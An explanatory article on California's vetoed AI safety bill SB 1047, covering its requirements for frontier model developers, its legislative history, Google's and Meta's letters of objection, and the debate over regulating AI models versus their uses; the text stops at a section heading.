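# Google's and Meta's objections to California's SB 1047

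## What would SB 1047 have required, and of which companies?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill that California's Legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. It would have required the companies that train the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep a written plan for controlling those risks, and the state Attorney General would have enforced it. Google and Meta both wrote to lawmakers in June 2024 to oppose the bill. The law would have mattered well beyond California, because the Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) counts 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies as based in the state.

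### Who wrote the bill, and why

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The 5 June text, *California Senate Bill SB1047* (California Legislature, 2024), lists Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. The bill also had three sponsors, which in California's legislature are outside organisations that promote a bill and often help to draft it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research group; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that works on AI.

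The fullest account of the bill as it stood in June 2024 is *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June. In his statement for the hearing, Wiener argued that the past decade had shown what happens when a new technology grows unchecked, and that the most powerful AI systems needed guardrails. The committee's staff cited the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed it. They also cited the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, for the view that rules which wait for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. The bill was designed for future models, which staff described as "so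 advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

### A text that changed in mid-June

The bill's main exemption changed in the same month that Google and Meta wrote. Until then, a developer could avoid most of the duties by showing, before training, that a model would be harmless. The March draft called this a "positive safety determination". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarizes the test as requiring the developer to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. By 5 June the drafters had renamed the exemption the limited duty exemption and relaxed the test to "reasonable assurance".

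The California Chamber of Commerce called the arrangement a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model it had not trained and, on the Chamber's reading, could not train a model it had not tested. That reading overstates the restriction, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it first adopted all the safeguards. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it was confusing to require a judgment about a model before it existed. Staff also saw little sense in fully exempting some large models from a bill premised on the idea that all models above a certain size are risky, and their amendments removed the exemption. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, as the CalMatters transcript shows, and the Assembly amended the bill on 20 June so that every developer of a covered model owed the same duties.

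### Which models, and which companies

A new model would have counted as a covered model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed them. A model would also have counted if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The March draft was broader because it had no dollar minimum and included any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations.

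Because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a fall in computing prices would have raised the effective computing threshold. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If cloud computing fell to half that price, the same run would cost $50 million, and the bill would cover only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, could have changed the computing threshold by regulation, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. Committee staff conceded that lawmakers might have to revisit the figure if cheaper models proved dangerous.

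No known model met the bill's threshold in June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of it, based on an analysis of Llama 3, which Meta had released in April. Committee staff thought it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause the kind of harm the bill addressed. The European Union's AI Act set a comparable threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Encode Justice told the committee that models above California's threshold would probably appear soon.

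The bill named no company. Coverage depended on being able to pay for a training run costing at least $100 million, which few companies could do. Google, with its Gemini models, and Meta, with Llama, were clearly among them. Both already trained models near the frontier, and using ten times the computing power of early 2024 models would have brought either company to the bill's threshold. A start-up that built a product on another company's model would have had no obligations as a developer unless it fine-tuned that model on an enormous scale.

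SB 1047 would have made a developer responsible for every "covered model derivative" as well as for the model it had trained. Derivatives included exact copies of the model, copies combined with other software or altered without further training, and copies fine-tuned with too little computing to make a new covered model, no matter who had made the copy or the change. Staff insisted on covering derivatives because the earlier draft exempted them from most duties, so a developer could have moved an unaltered copy of its model to another set of machines and claimed that the copy was exempt.

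### What counted as a critical harm

All the main duties refer to "critical harm", which a covered model or a derivative might either cause or enable. The June text had four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
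- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting autonomously, where the same conduct by a human would be a serious or violent felony;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill had one exclusion, for harm from information that a model outputs if the public could already get that information elsewhere. The 5 June draft had excluded more, covering only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Staff objected that this might leave out a robot's stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. They said their own narrower wording was also imperfect, because the public source might itself be the output of another advanced AI, and Wiener committed to keep working on it.

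### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with precautions that took account of sophisticated and well-resourced attackers. The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives under its control. Finally, it would have had to write a safety and security protocol, on which most of the other duties depended.

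The protocol would have had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The developer had to specify which tests and results would be enough to provide that assurance, and describe the testing procedure in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. The protocol also had to address what might happen after other people modified the model, and state when the developer would order a shutdown. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to send the Frontier Model Division a copy at the outset and an updated one within ten business days of any change, and review the whole protocol every year.

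The developer could decide much of the content itself. It had to consider guidance from the Division and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it did not need an official's approval before it began training. Staff stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

Before using or releasing a finished model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. It would also have had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace actions by the model or its derivatives back to the model responsible. From 1 January 2028, it would have needed a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor accredited by the Division.

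The strictest rule prohibited developers from using a covered model commercially or publicly, or offering it to others for such use, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm. The earlier draft had told developers to "refrain" from release. Staff worried that this word required only an effort, so they replaced it with a flat prohibition. Their amendments also removed a clause against starting to train a model while such a risk remained, so the prohibition in the June text covered use and release.

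SB 1047 would have required the developer to certify its compliance within 30 days of a model's release, under penalty of perjury, and again every year for as long as the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification, which included an estimate of the critical harms the model might cause and of the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. The developer also had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good grounds to believe it had occurred. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), a critical failure of the controls around a model, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. An event counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

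The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged these requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. But companies had promised to do this voluntarily, so the comparison does not show how burdensome the same steps would be once a court could examine them.

### Data centres, employees and a public computing cluster

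The bill also placed duties on operators of computing clusters, which it defined as sets of networked machines, suitable for training AI, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and what the work was for, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep these records for seven years, give them to the state on request, and be able to shut down the machines involved. Google rents out computing through Google Cloud, so it could have had these duties as well as a developer's. Meta, which built its data centres mainly for its own products, would have been much less affected. Cluster operators, and developers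 that sold access to covered models, would also have had to publish uniform prices.

The bill would have barred developers from preventing or punishing disclosures to the Attorney General by employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the company was out of compliance. Developers would also have had to tell staff working on covered models about these rights.

The Frontier Model Division would have read the certifications, issued guidance, accredited the auditors and charged fees to cover its costs. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised it, with one seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Division could have advised the Attorney General on possible violations, but only the Attorney General could have brought the state's case.

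The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, to give start-ups, researchers and community groups access to computing on a scale that few of them could afford. In June the plan still placed CalCompute in the state's Department of Technology, which would have hired consultants to design it, but Wiener had agreed to move it to California's university system.

### From introduction to veto

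The main steps and votes, in the official record as FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduces it, were these:

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | |
| 21 May | Senate passage | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 20 June | Amendment of the text after that hearing | |
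| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 19 and 22 August | Further amendments | |
| 28 August | Assembly passage | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agreement to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Governor's veto | |

Sources differ slightly on the totals for the last two votes. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from the senator's office, gives 49–15 for the Assembly vote, and the office's later release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives 29–9 for the final vote.

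Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August. Outside the Senate, opposition came mainly from business groups until mid-June. The list of opponents for the 18 June hearing included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, but did not list Google or Meta by name. Both companies stated their objections in their own letters that month.

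## What did Google and Meta each say, and how did their positions differ?

Google and Meta both argued that SB 1047 would hold back AI in California, but they took different official positions. Google opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Meta registered "concerns", a milder formal position, but its criticism was at least as severe, and in August one of its policy managers doubted that the text could easily be fixed. Meta's case also centered on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

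### Trade associations spoke first

*Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter, reported that Google and Meta had watched the bill closely but left most of the public argument to trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. This lasted for about four months after Wiener introduced the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill by early April. In a bulletin on the Senate Judiciary Committee's vote, CalChamber (2024) called the requirements confusing and infeasible and argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. In May a coalition of associations sent the Senate Appropriations Committee a letter, which the Software and Information Industry Association published on its website (SIIA, 2024). Among other things, the coalition complained that the limited duty exemption gave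 developers no relief until they could show that they qualified for it. Until then, a developer with a harmless model had the same duties as one with a dangerous model, including building a shutdown capability.

Meta and IBM founded one of the groups, the AI Alliance, in December 2023 to promote open AI development. The Alliance says it publicly raised concerns about the bill in May 2024, chiefly about burdens on open-source developers. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, it used Meta's Llama 3 as an example of what open release makes possible, citing over a million downloads and more than 600 derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But the Alliance also included universities and other companies, so its statement is not evidence of what Meta itself argued.

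By the hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed 19 organisations as opposed to the bill and two more as opposed unless it was amended. Some had little to do with AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, argued that lawmakers should regulate high-risk applications rather than the technology itself. It also objected to vague requirements, inconsistency with federal rules and penalties for failing to foresee what other people might do with a model. The Chamber of Progress thought the bill would entrench the leading companies by favouring the largest existing models, and models built on them, over entirely new ones.

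Google and Meta may have agreed with some or all of this. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill directly or members of groups that were, but it cautioned that a member does not necessarily support every position its trade group takes.

Google and Meta also left others to speak against the bill at the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, after both had sent letters of their own. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), shows two main opposition witnesses: Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks. Eleven more people, none of them representing Google or Meta, then gave their names and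 stated their opposition. They included representatives of TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Lawmakers therefore could not question either company. Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opponents whether they had signed the industry's voluntary safety commitments and, if not, why not. The question was better suited to AI developers, but Stoica replied that a mandate would be premature and that the state should first fund research into how models work and how to test them.

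### Google's letter

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, sent the company's letter to Assembly members and the Newsom administration in June. According to Korte and Gardiner's summary, she argued that the bill would unintentionally undercut innovation without doing much about known risks and harms. The second point matters as much as the first because a lawmaker might accept some loss of innovation in return for a gain in safety, and Friend denied that the bill would bring California much of one.

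Korte and Gardiner do not report which "known" risks Friend meant. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that some critics thought the bill focused on remote catastrophes at the expense of privacy and misinformation. Friend may have meant the same problems, but the article does not attribute that criticism to Google.

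In its most quoted line, Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, according to *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a CalMatters story carried by The Markup. Reuters attributed a nearly identical claim to Meta.

This wording more likely came from Google. The CalMatters story quotes both companies in the same sentence and attributes a different line to Meta, that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". A reporter who compared the two letters would have been less likely to confuse them. Still, Meta could have made a similar point elsewhere in its five-page letter, and then both reports would be right.

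The comparison with the rest of the world was bold, whoever wrote it, because the European Union's AI Act had a lower computing threshold than SB 1047 and so reached smaller models. But the two laws imposed different duties, so the threshold alone does not show which was harder on developers.

### Meta's letter

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent a five-page letter on 25 June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes it as a letter to Wiener, while Korte and Gardiner report that it went to Governor Newsom's staff and key lawmakers. Most likely, Sherman addressed it to Wiener and copied in the others. Korte and Gardiner also note that Meta had never before spoken out about state-level AI regulation.

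Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of developing the most capable models safely and responsibly, but he thought the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. He wrote that it would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that start-ups and small businesses depend on, rely on standards that did not exist, and fragment regulation (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

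Sherman's complaint about standards concerned the safety tests that developers would have had to specify. He wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" (agreed tests that give comparable results for different models) for this kind of testing, and that industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks and testing frameworks to use. He therefore argued that the bill imposed "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

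Sherman argued that the bill would effectively make developers liable for situations they had no means of preventing. He argued that this risk would make companies less willing to release models openly, because they cannot control what strangers do with their copies. If fewer companies released models openly, the market might shrink to a handful of models. Start-ups and small businesses would then lose an important way of competing, since many build products on models that someone else has paid to train.

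This explains how a bill aimed at training runs costing over $100 million could, according to Meta, hurt companies that would never spend close to that much. The claim about small businesses therefore depended on the claim about open release. If developers would have kept releasing their models anyway, most of the harm to start-ups would disappear. Korte and Gardiner noted that Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage start-ups, was making a similar argument. Critics of the bill at Y Combinator had also claimed that developers could go to prison, but that claim should not be attributed to Meta.

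Sherman predicted that the bill would make AI less safe, which went further than Friend's reported argument for Google that it would do little about known risks. When companies object to regulatory fragmentation, they usually mean having to follow different rules in different places. A state law could create that problem even if its contents were sensible, so amending the bill's safety duties would not have fully answered this objection.

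### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered in a statement the same day that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing." The Washington Examiner reports that he was grateful for feedback and promised to keep talking to people with different interests in the bill, but warned that some in the technology sector opposed any AI regulation, however narrow. According to Korte and Gardiner, he stressed that the Attorney General would enforce the law only in limited and extreme circumstances. He called the claim about prison "false and absurd".

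Wiener was right that the bill did not regulate ordinary start-ups or prohibit open release. But Sherman reportedly argued that developers would choose to release fewer models and that start-ups would suffer as a result. To rebut that, Wiener needed to show that the legal risk was too small to change developers' behaviour. His remark about enforcement partly did this, and he made the case more fully at the hearing on 2 July.

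There the committee's chair, Ash Kalra, asked about developers' liability for models they had released openly. Wiener replied that people could already sue such developers under existing law. He added that Meta, which he believed to be the biggest developer of open models, had publicly committed to safety testing and said it was doing that testing. This somewhat weakened Sherman's complaint about missing benchmarks, because Meta must have had some tests in mind when it made the commitment. However, choosing its own tests is different from having to convince a court that they were good enough.

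### Why the letters also went to the governor

Both companies wrote to the governor's office as well as to legislators, although the bill was two months from a final vote. Legislators had so far put up little resistance to the bill, and Korte and Gardiner judged that warnings about damage to the technology industry were having little effect on them but might have more on Newsom.

Governor Newsom had already given the bill's opponents some encouragement. At a San Francisco summit in May, he had warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much or chased "the shiny object", though he also said the state had "an obligation to lead". In his State of the State address, on the same day as Sherman's letter, he praised California's start-ups and compared the arrival of AI to an industrial revolution. He had not taken a position on SB 1047, but both companies'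 argument about California's competitiveness was well suited to him.

### Which draft were the companies writing about?

The bill changed during June, so the dates of the letters affect how to read them. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists versions dated 16 May, 5 June, 20 June and 3 July.

Sherman wrote five days after the 20 June version of the bill appeared. That version had dropped the limited duty exemption and stated that a developer did not have to be able to shut down copies outside its control. If he was working from it, his complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" must have rested on other duties, such as guarding against dangerous modifications of a released model. If he was working from the earlier text, he might also have meant the shutdown rule, whose exceptions the California Chamber of Commerce had found hard to interpret. His complaint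 about missing benchmarks applies to either version, since both relied on testing.

Google's letter is harder to match to a version of the bill. Korte and Gardiner, writing on 26 June, say only that Friend sent it that month. She could have been responding to the 5 June text, the 20 June text or, if she wrote in the first days of the month, the May version. Neither company was commenting on the version Newsom vetoed, because the Assembly amended the bill substantially in August.

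### Formal positions in July

According to Transformer, the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 listed Google as "oppose unless amended", Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as simply opposed. Committee staff record the positions of organisations that write to them about a bill. No large technology company had publicly supported SB 1047.

An organisation that takes an "oppose unless amended" position opposes the bill as it stands but indicates that it would withdraw its opposition if lawmakers made certain changes. "Concerns" is weaker because it does not commit the organisation to opposing the bill. Meta's label probably came from Sherman, who wrote of "significant concerns".

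The labels do not reliably show how far apart the companies were. Meta described its position as "concerns", but Sherman had said that the bill misunderstood the technology it regulated, which is a more basic objection than a request for a few corrections. Google's position implied that it could stop opposing SB 1047 if the bill were changed. Press accounts of Friend's letter do not list the changes she wanted, so they do not show whether Google was asking for modest edits or a different bill.

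### What Meta said in August

At a meeting in early August, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that Meta was "aligned with the way (Wiener) describes the bill" and with Wiener's goals. But the company remained worried about the effect on AI innovation, "particularly in California, and particularly on open source innovation". McKinley called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

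Red-lining a bill means marking up its text with proposed deletions and additions. McKinley's remark may mean that Meta saw the problem in the bill's basic design. If the company objected to making developers responsible for what others did with their models, changing a definition or a deadline would not have resolved that objection. The remark could also mean that Meta preferred no bill and saw little advantage in negotiating over one.

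Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, instead proposed changes that might win its support. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it asked for the bill to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, with less enforcement before any harm occurred. It also wanted lawmakers to drop the Frontier Model Division, The Markup reports. On 15 August, Wiener announced major amendments, including the removal of the Division, and said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. Meta declined to discuss the new amendments with the Los Angeles Times.

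Anthropic's experience shows that a developer could still obtain changes at this stage by asking for them, but Meta may have needed much larger changes and might not have obtained them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also criticised the bill in posts on X. He argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. LeCun often spoke for himself on policy, so Sherman and McKinley better represent the company's official position.

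### The two companies compared

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Author and date of letter | Alice Friend, June 2024 | Rob Sherman, 25 June 2024 |
| Recipients | Assembly members and the Newsom administration | Wiener, other key lawmakers and the governor's staff |
| Formal position in July | Oppose unless amended | "Concerns" |
| Main complaint | Less innovation, with little protection against known risks | Liability for harms that developers could not prevent, leading to fewer open models |
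| Changes requested | Implied by its formal position; press accounts list none | Press accounts list none; McKinley called the bill hard to fix |
| How it supplied its main models | Sold access to closed Gemini models | Gave away the Llama models |
| Duties as a cloud provider | Yes, through Google Cloud | Few or none |

The companies' businesses help explain the difference in emphasis, although this is an inference and neither company presented its objections that way. Google ran Gemini on machines it controlled, so it could monitor how customers used the model, block some of them, or withdraw the model. Meta had no such control over copies of Llama that people had downloaded. A law that held the original developer responsible for modified copies was therefore a bigger problem for Meta.

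Meta told the Los Angeles Times that people had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times since April, and The Markup reports more than 300 million downloads for Llama. The April models were well below the bill's threshold, but if Meta had released a much larger Llama the same way, it could have had obligations for a very large number of derivatives.

Under SB 1047, Google would have had duties both as a developer and, through Google Cloud, as a cluster operator that had to identify customers doing very large training runs. The June text required operators to record the internet addresses from which those customers connected and to check their details again each time they returned for another run of that size. These cloud rules gave Google a commercial reason to dislike the bill that Meta largely lacked. But press accounts of Friend's letter do not mention the rules, and there is no good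 basis for saying that they drove Google's opposition.

Google, like Meta, had some interest in open development, though its most powerful models in 2024 were not open. The Markup points out that Google released BERT, an influential early language model, as open source in 2018. Google had also made TensorFlow, a widely used set of tools for building AI, open source.

Others were blunter about the companies' motives. Transformer said the large companies probably opposed the bill because it was aimed at them and not at start-ups. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows whether the objections were correct, since a company can have a financial interest in a sound argument.

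### Whistleblowers and the companies' own employees

According to The Markup, Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about whistleblower protection, one of the bill's main parts, in their lengthy letters to lawmakers or elsewhere. When CalMatters asked about the provisions, Google declined to comment and Meta declined to make McKinley available.

Existing law mainly protected the companies' employees when they reported violations of the law. By August, SB 1047's whistleblower provisions would also have protected them when they told the Attorney General or the state's labor commissioner about a model capable of causing critical harm. This was meant to cover dangers that no law yet addressed. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had published a letter asking for stronger protection for the same reason. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI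 earlier in the year and supported SB 1047 partly because of its whistleblower rules.

Google and Meta may have had no objection to these rules, or they may have disliked them but seen little to gain from arguing publicly against protection for their own workers, especially after OpenAI drew criticism for the restrictive agreements it asked departing staff to sign. Either way, the two companies' reported objections did not address a substantial part of the bill.

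Some Google and Meta employees openly disagreed with their companies about the bill as a whole. In September, after the Legislature passed it, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in its favour. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reports that the signatories included staff of both firms, including some at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They signed as individuals and were a tiny fraction of the two workforces, so the letter is weak evidence of what most employees thought. But it showed Newsom that some people who worked for the companies opposing SB 1047 wanted him to sign it.

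## Should the law apply to AI models or to their uses?

SB 1047 placed most of its duties on the companies that develop AI models. Many opponents thought the law should instead regulate how people use those models. If they were right, new definitions and later deadlines would not have fixed the bill, because it would still have regulated developers rather than uses.

### Who made the argument

On 26 March 2024, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of eight business groups, which were concerned that SB 1047 "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications" (letter available from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, CCIA 2024). One of the groups was TechNet, whose members included Google and Meta, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely 2024).

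In April, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that the bill regulated developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications". In August, it and seven other organisations wrote to Newsom that amendments could not fix the bill's fundamental problem, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". NetChoice (2024) published the letter.

There is less evidence that Google and Meta argued in their own names for regulating uses. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) attributes the argument to Google, Meta, OpenAI and the trade associations together, without quoting any of them. The passages that journalists quoted from the two companies' letters make other points. Google complained that the bill would do little about known risks, and Meta that it misunderstood the technology. Both complaints are close to the argument, but neither is a call to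 regulate uses. Yann LeCun did call for that, in his own posts on X. Google and Meta probably agreed with their associations on this, but the wording comes from the associations.

### The steps of the argument

The same general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write software or explain how a virus spreads, and its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it. Much of the risk therefore depends on who deploys the model and where. An error in a film recommendation does little harm, while an error in a hospital could kill someone. The amount of computing used to train a model does not show which of these uses it will have.

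Existing law also punishes many harmful uses, whatever tool the offender chooses. In September 2024 a coalition asked Newsom for a veto, arguing among other things that existing law already held bad actors accountable (CCIA, 2024). The August letter said that legislators could fill any gaps with new laws against the misuse itself. On this view, the law should place duties on organisations that deploy AI in risky settings and punish people who misuse it. Newsom adopted part of this argument in his veto message.

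In a short August appeal to Assembly members, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition compared SB 1047 to a law requiring the designers of powerful engines to guarantee that nobody could ever use one to build a dangerous car. The comparison overstates what the bill required, since even the June text said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The law can also make the company that builds a car test it, whereas there may be no such company between a model's developer and a criminal who gets help from the model.

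The coalition also exaggerated how far the bill regulated development. Developers had duties before training, but by late June the bill's strictest rule applied to using or releasing a finished model.

Daylami also argued that small models could be more dangerous than large ones, which made the bill both too broad and too narrow. This was a fair criticism of a computing threshold, but it did not support regulating uses instead of models. If some small models are dangerous, lawmakers need a better way to identify dangerous models, and the law would still apply to models.

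### A model that could help attack a power grid

The bill's critical harms included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) gave the shutdown of the electric grid as an example. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model turns out to be very good at breaking into industrial control systems. An electric utility wants to use it to schedule power, and a criminal group wants to use it to cause a blackout. The table compares the June 2024 text with a hypothetical law of the kind the coalition preferred.

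| Moment | SB 1047 | A law on high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer protects the model against theft, builds a shutdown capability and specifies its safety tests. A cloud company renting out the machines checks who the customer is. | No duties |
| Before release | The developer tests whether the model could enable such an attack, adds safeguards, and holds the model back if the risk is still unreasonable. | No duties |
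| The utility installs the model | No duties for the utility | The utility assesses the risks, tests the system in its own control room and keeps staff in charge. |
| Criminals use the model to break in | The developer reports the incident within 72 hours of learning of it, and must be able to shut down the copies it controls. | The criminals break existing computer-crime law. |
| After the blackout | The Attorney General can sue a developer that broke its duties. | Prosecutors can charge the criminals if police find them. |

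Prosecutors could also have charged the criminals if SB 1047 had become law, because the bill left other laws in place. The main difference is that the law on uses would not require anyone to find out, before criminals got hold of the model, whether it could black out a city. SB 1047 had a different gap, because a utility that connected an unreliable model to its control room would have had no obligations to the state under the bill.

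A defender of use-based regulation could answer that the state should protect the grid directly. American power companies already have to meet cybersecurity standards for the main transmission network, and stricter ones would help against every attacker, including those using a foreign model or one too small for SB 1047 to cover. This is a good argument for stronger grid security, but it applies much less to a new pathogen, another of Wiener's examples, because nobody can secure a whole population the way a utility secures its computers.

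### Why supporters wanted duties before release

Rules for high-risk deployments work when the deployer is a hospital, bank or utility that regulators can inspect. The criminals in the example would not file a risk assessment. Punishing them afterwards might also do little good, because they could be abroad and a prison sentence would not undo mass casualties.

The developer, by contrast, can test a model for dangerous abilities while the only copies are on machines it controls. Outsiders can do so only if the developer gives them access. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. According to Kohler, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported the bill, argued that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm, and that developers cannot remove that risk by banning illegal activity in their terms of service.

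This case for early duties depends on the strength of the evidence that models could seriously help attackers. The groups behind the August letter called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* expressed some sympathy for this view because existing models had shown no risk of catastrophic harm. Wiener cited reports that leading models were quickly getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. Supporters in 2024 were relying mostly on a forecast. That was a reasonable basis for requiring tests, which cost little compared with a $100 million training run, but a weaker one for keeping a model off the market without a worrying test result.

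The two approaches also overlap more when a company keeps its model on its own servers. Google both developed Gemini and sold access to it, so even a law on uses could have required Google to watch for customers who were probing grid software. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued in a 2026 article that a draft bill in the House of Representatives would let companies pass responsibility back and forth, because it gave developers and deployers different duties and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both developers and deployers. Meta, however, gave Llama's weights away, so a law that applied only to deployers would have required much less of it than SB 1047.

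California could regulate both AI models and their uses. Wiener wrote in August 2024 that about 30 AI bills were still before the Legislature, and he listed nine that dealt with particular uses. One would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools, and another would have made large platforms block or label deceptive election content. He said that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of these bills. If so, those companies' preference for regulating uses had limits. But Wiener did not name the companies, so his remark does not show whether they included Google or Meta.

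### The European Union regulates both

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, as systems like ChatGPT spread, and the act became law in 2024.

The final EU AI Act bans a few uses and imposes detailed duties on high-risk ones. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties resemble SB 1047's, but the EU threshold is lower and there is no minimum training cost. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but not under SB 1047. Under the EU act, however, a developer can argue that its model poses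 no systemic risk despite its size, an exemption missing from the June text of SB 1047.

The act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, so it could cover the utility's system in the grid example. It would not cover the criminals' plan, because they have no product for a regulator to approve. The rules for general-purpose models address that danger by requiring the developer to look for it. European legislators thus treated the two sets of rules as complements.

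The European example also suggests that regulating uses is not the lighter option. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that use-based rules can be just as onerous as rules for models, and are often much more so. Every business that adopts AI for a regulated purpose may have to comply, and the cost may deter some from using it at all. SB 1047 would have placed most of its costs on a handful of very large developers.

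### Regulating the company

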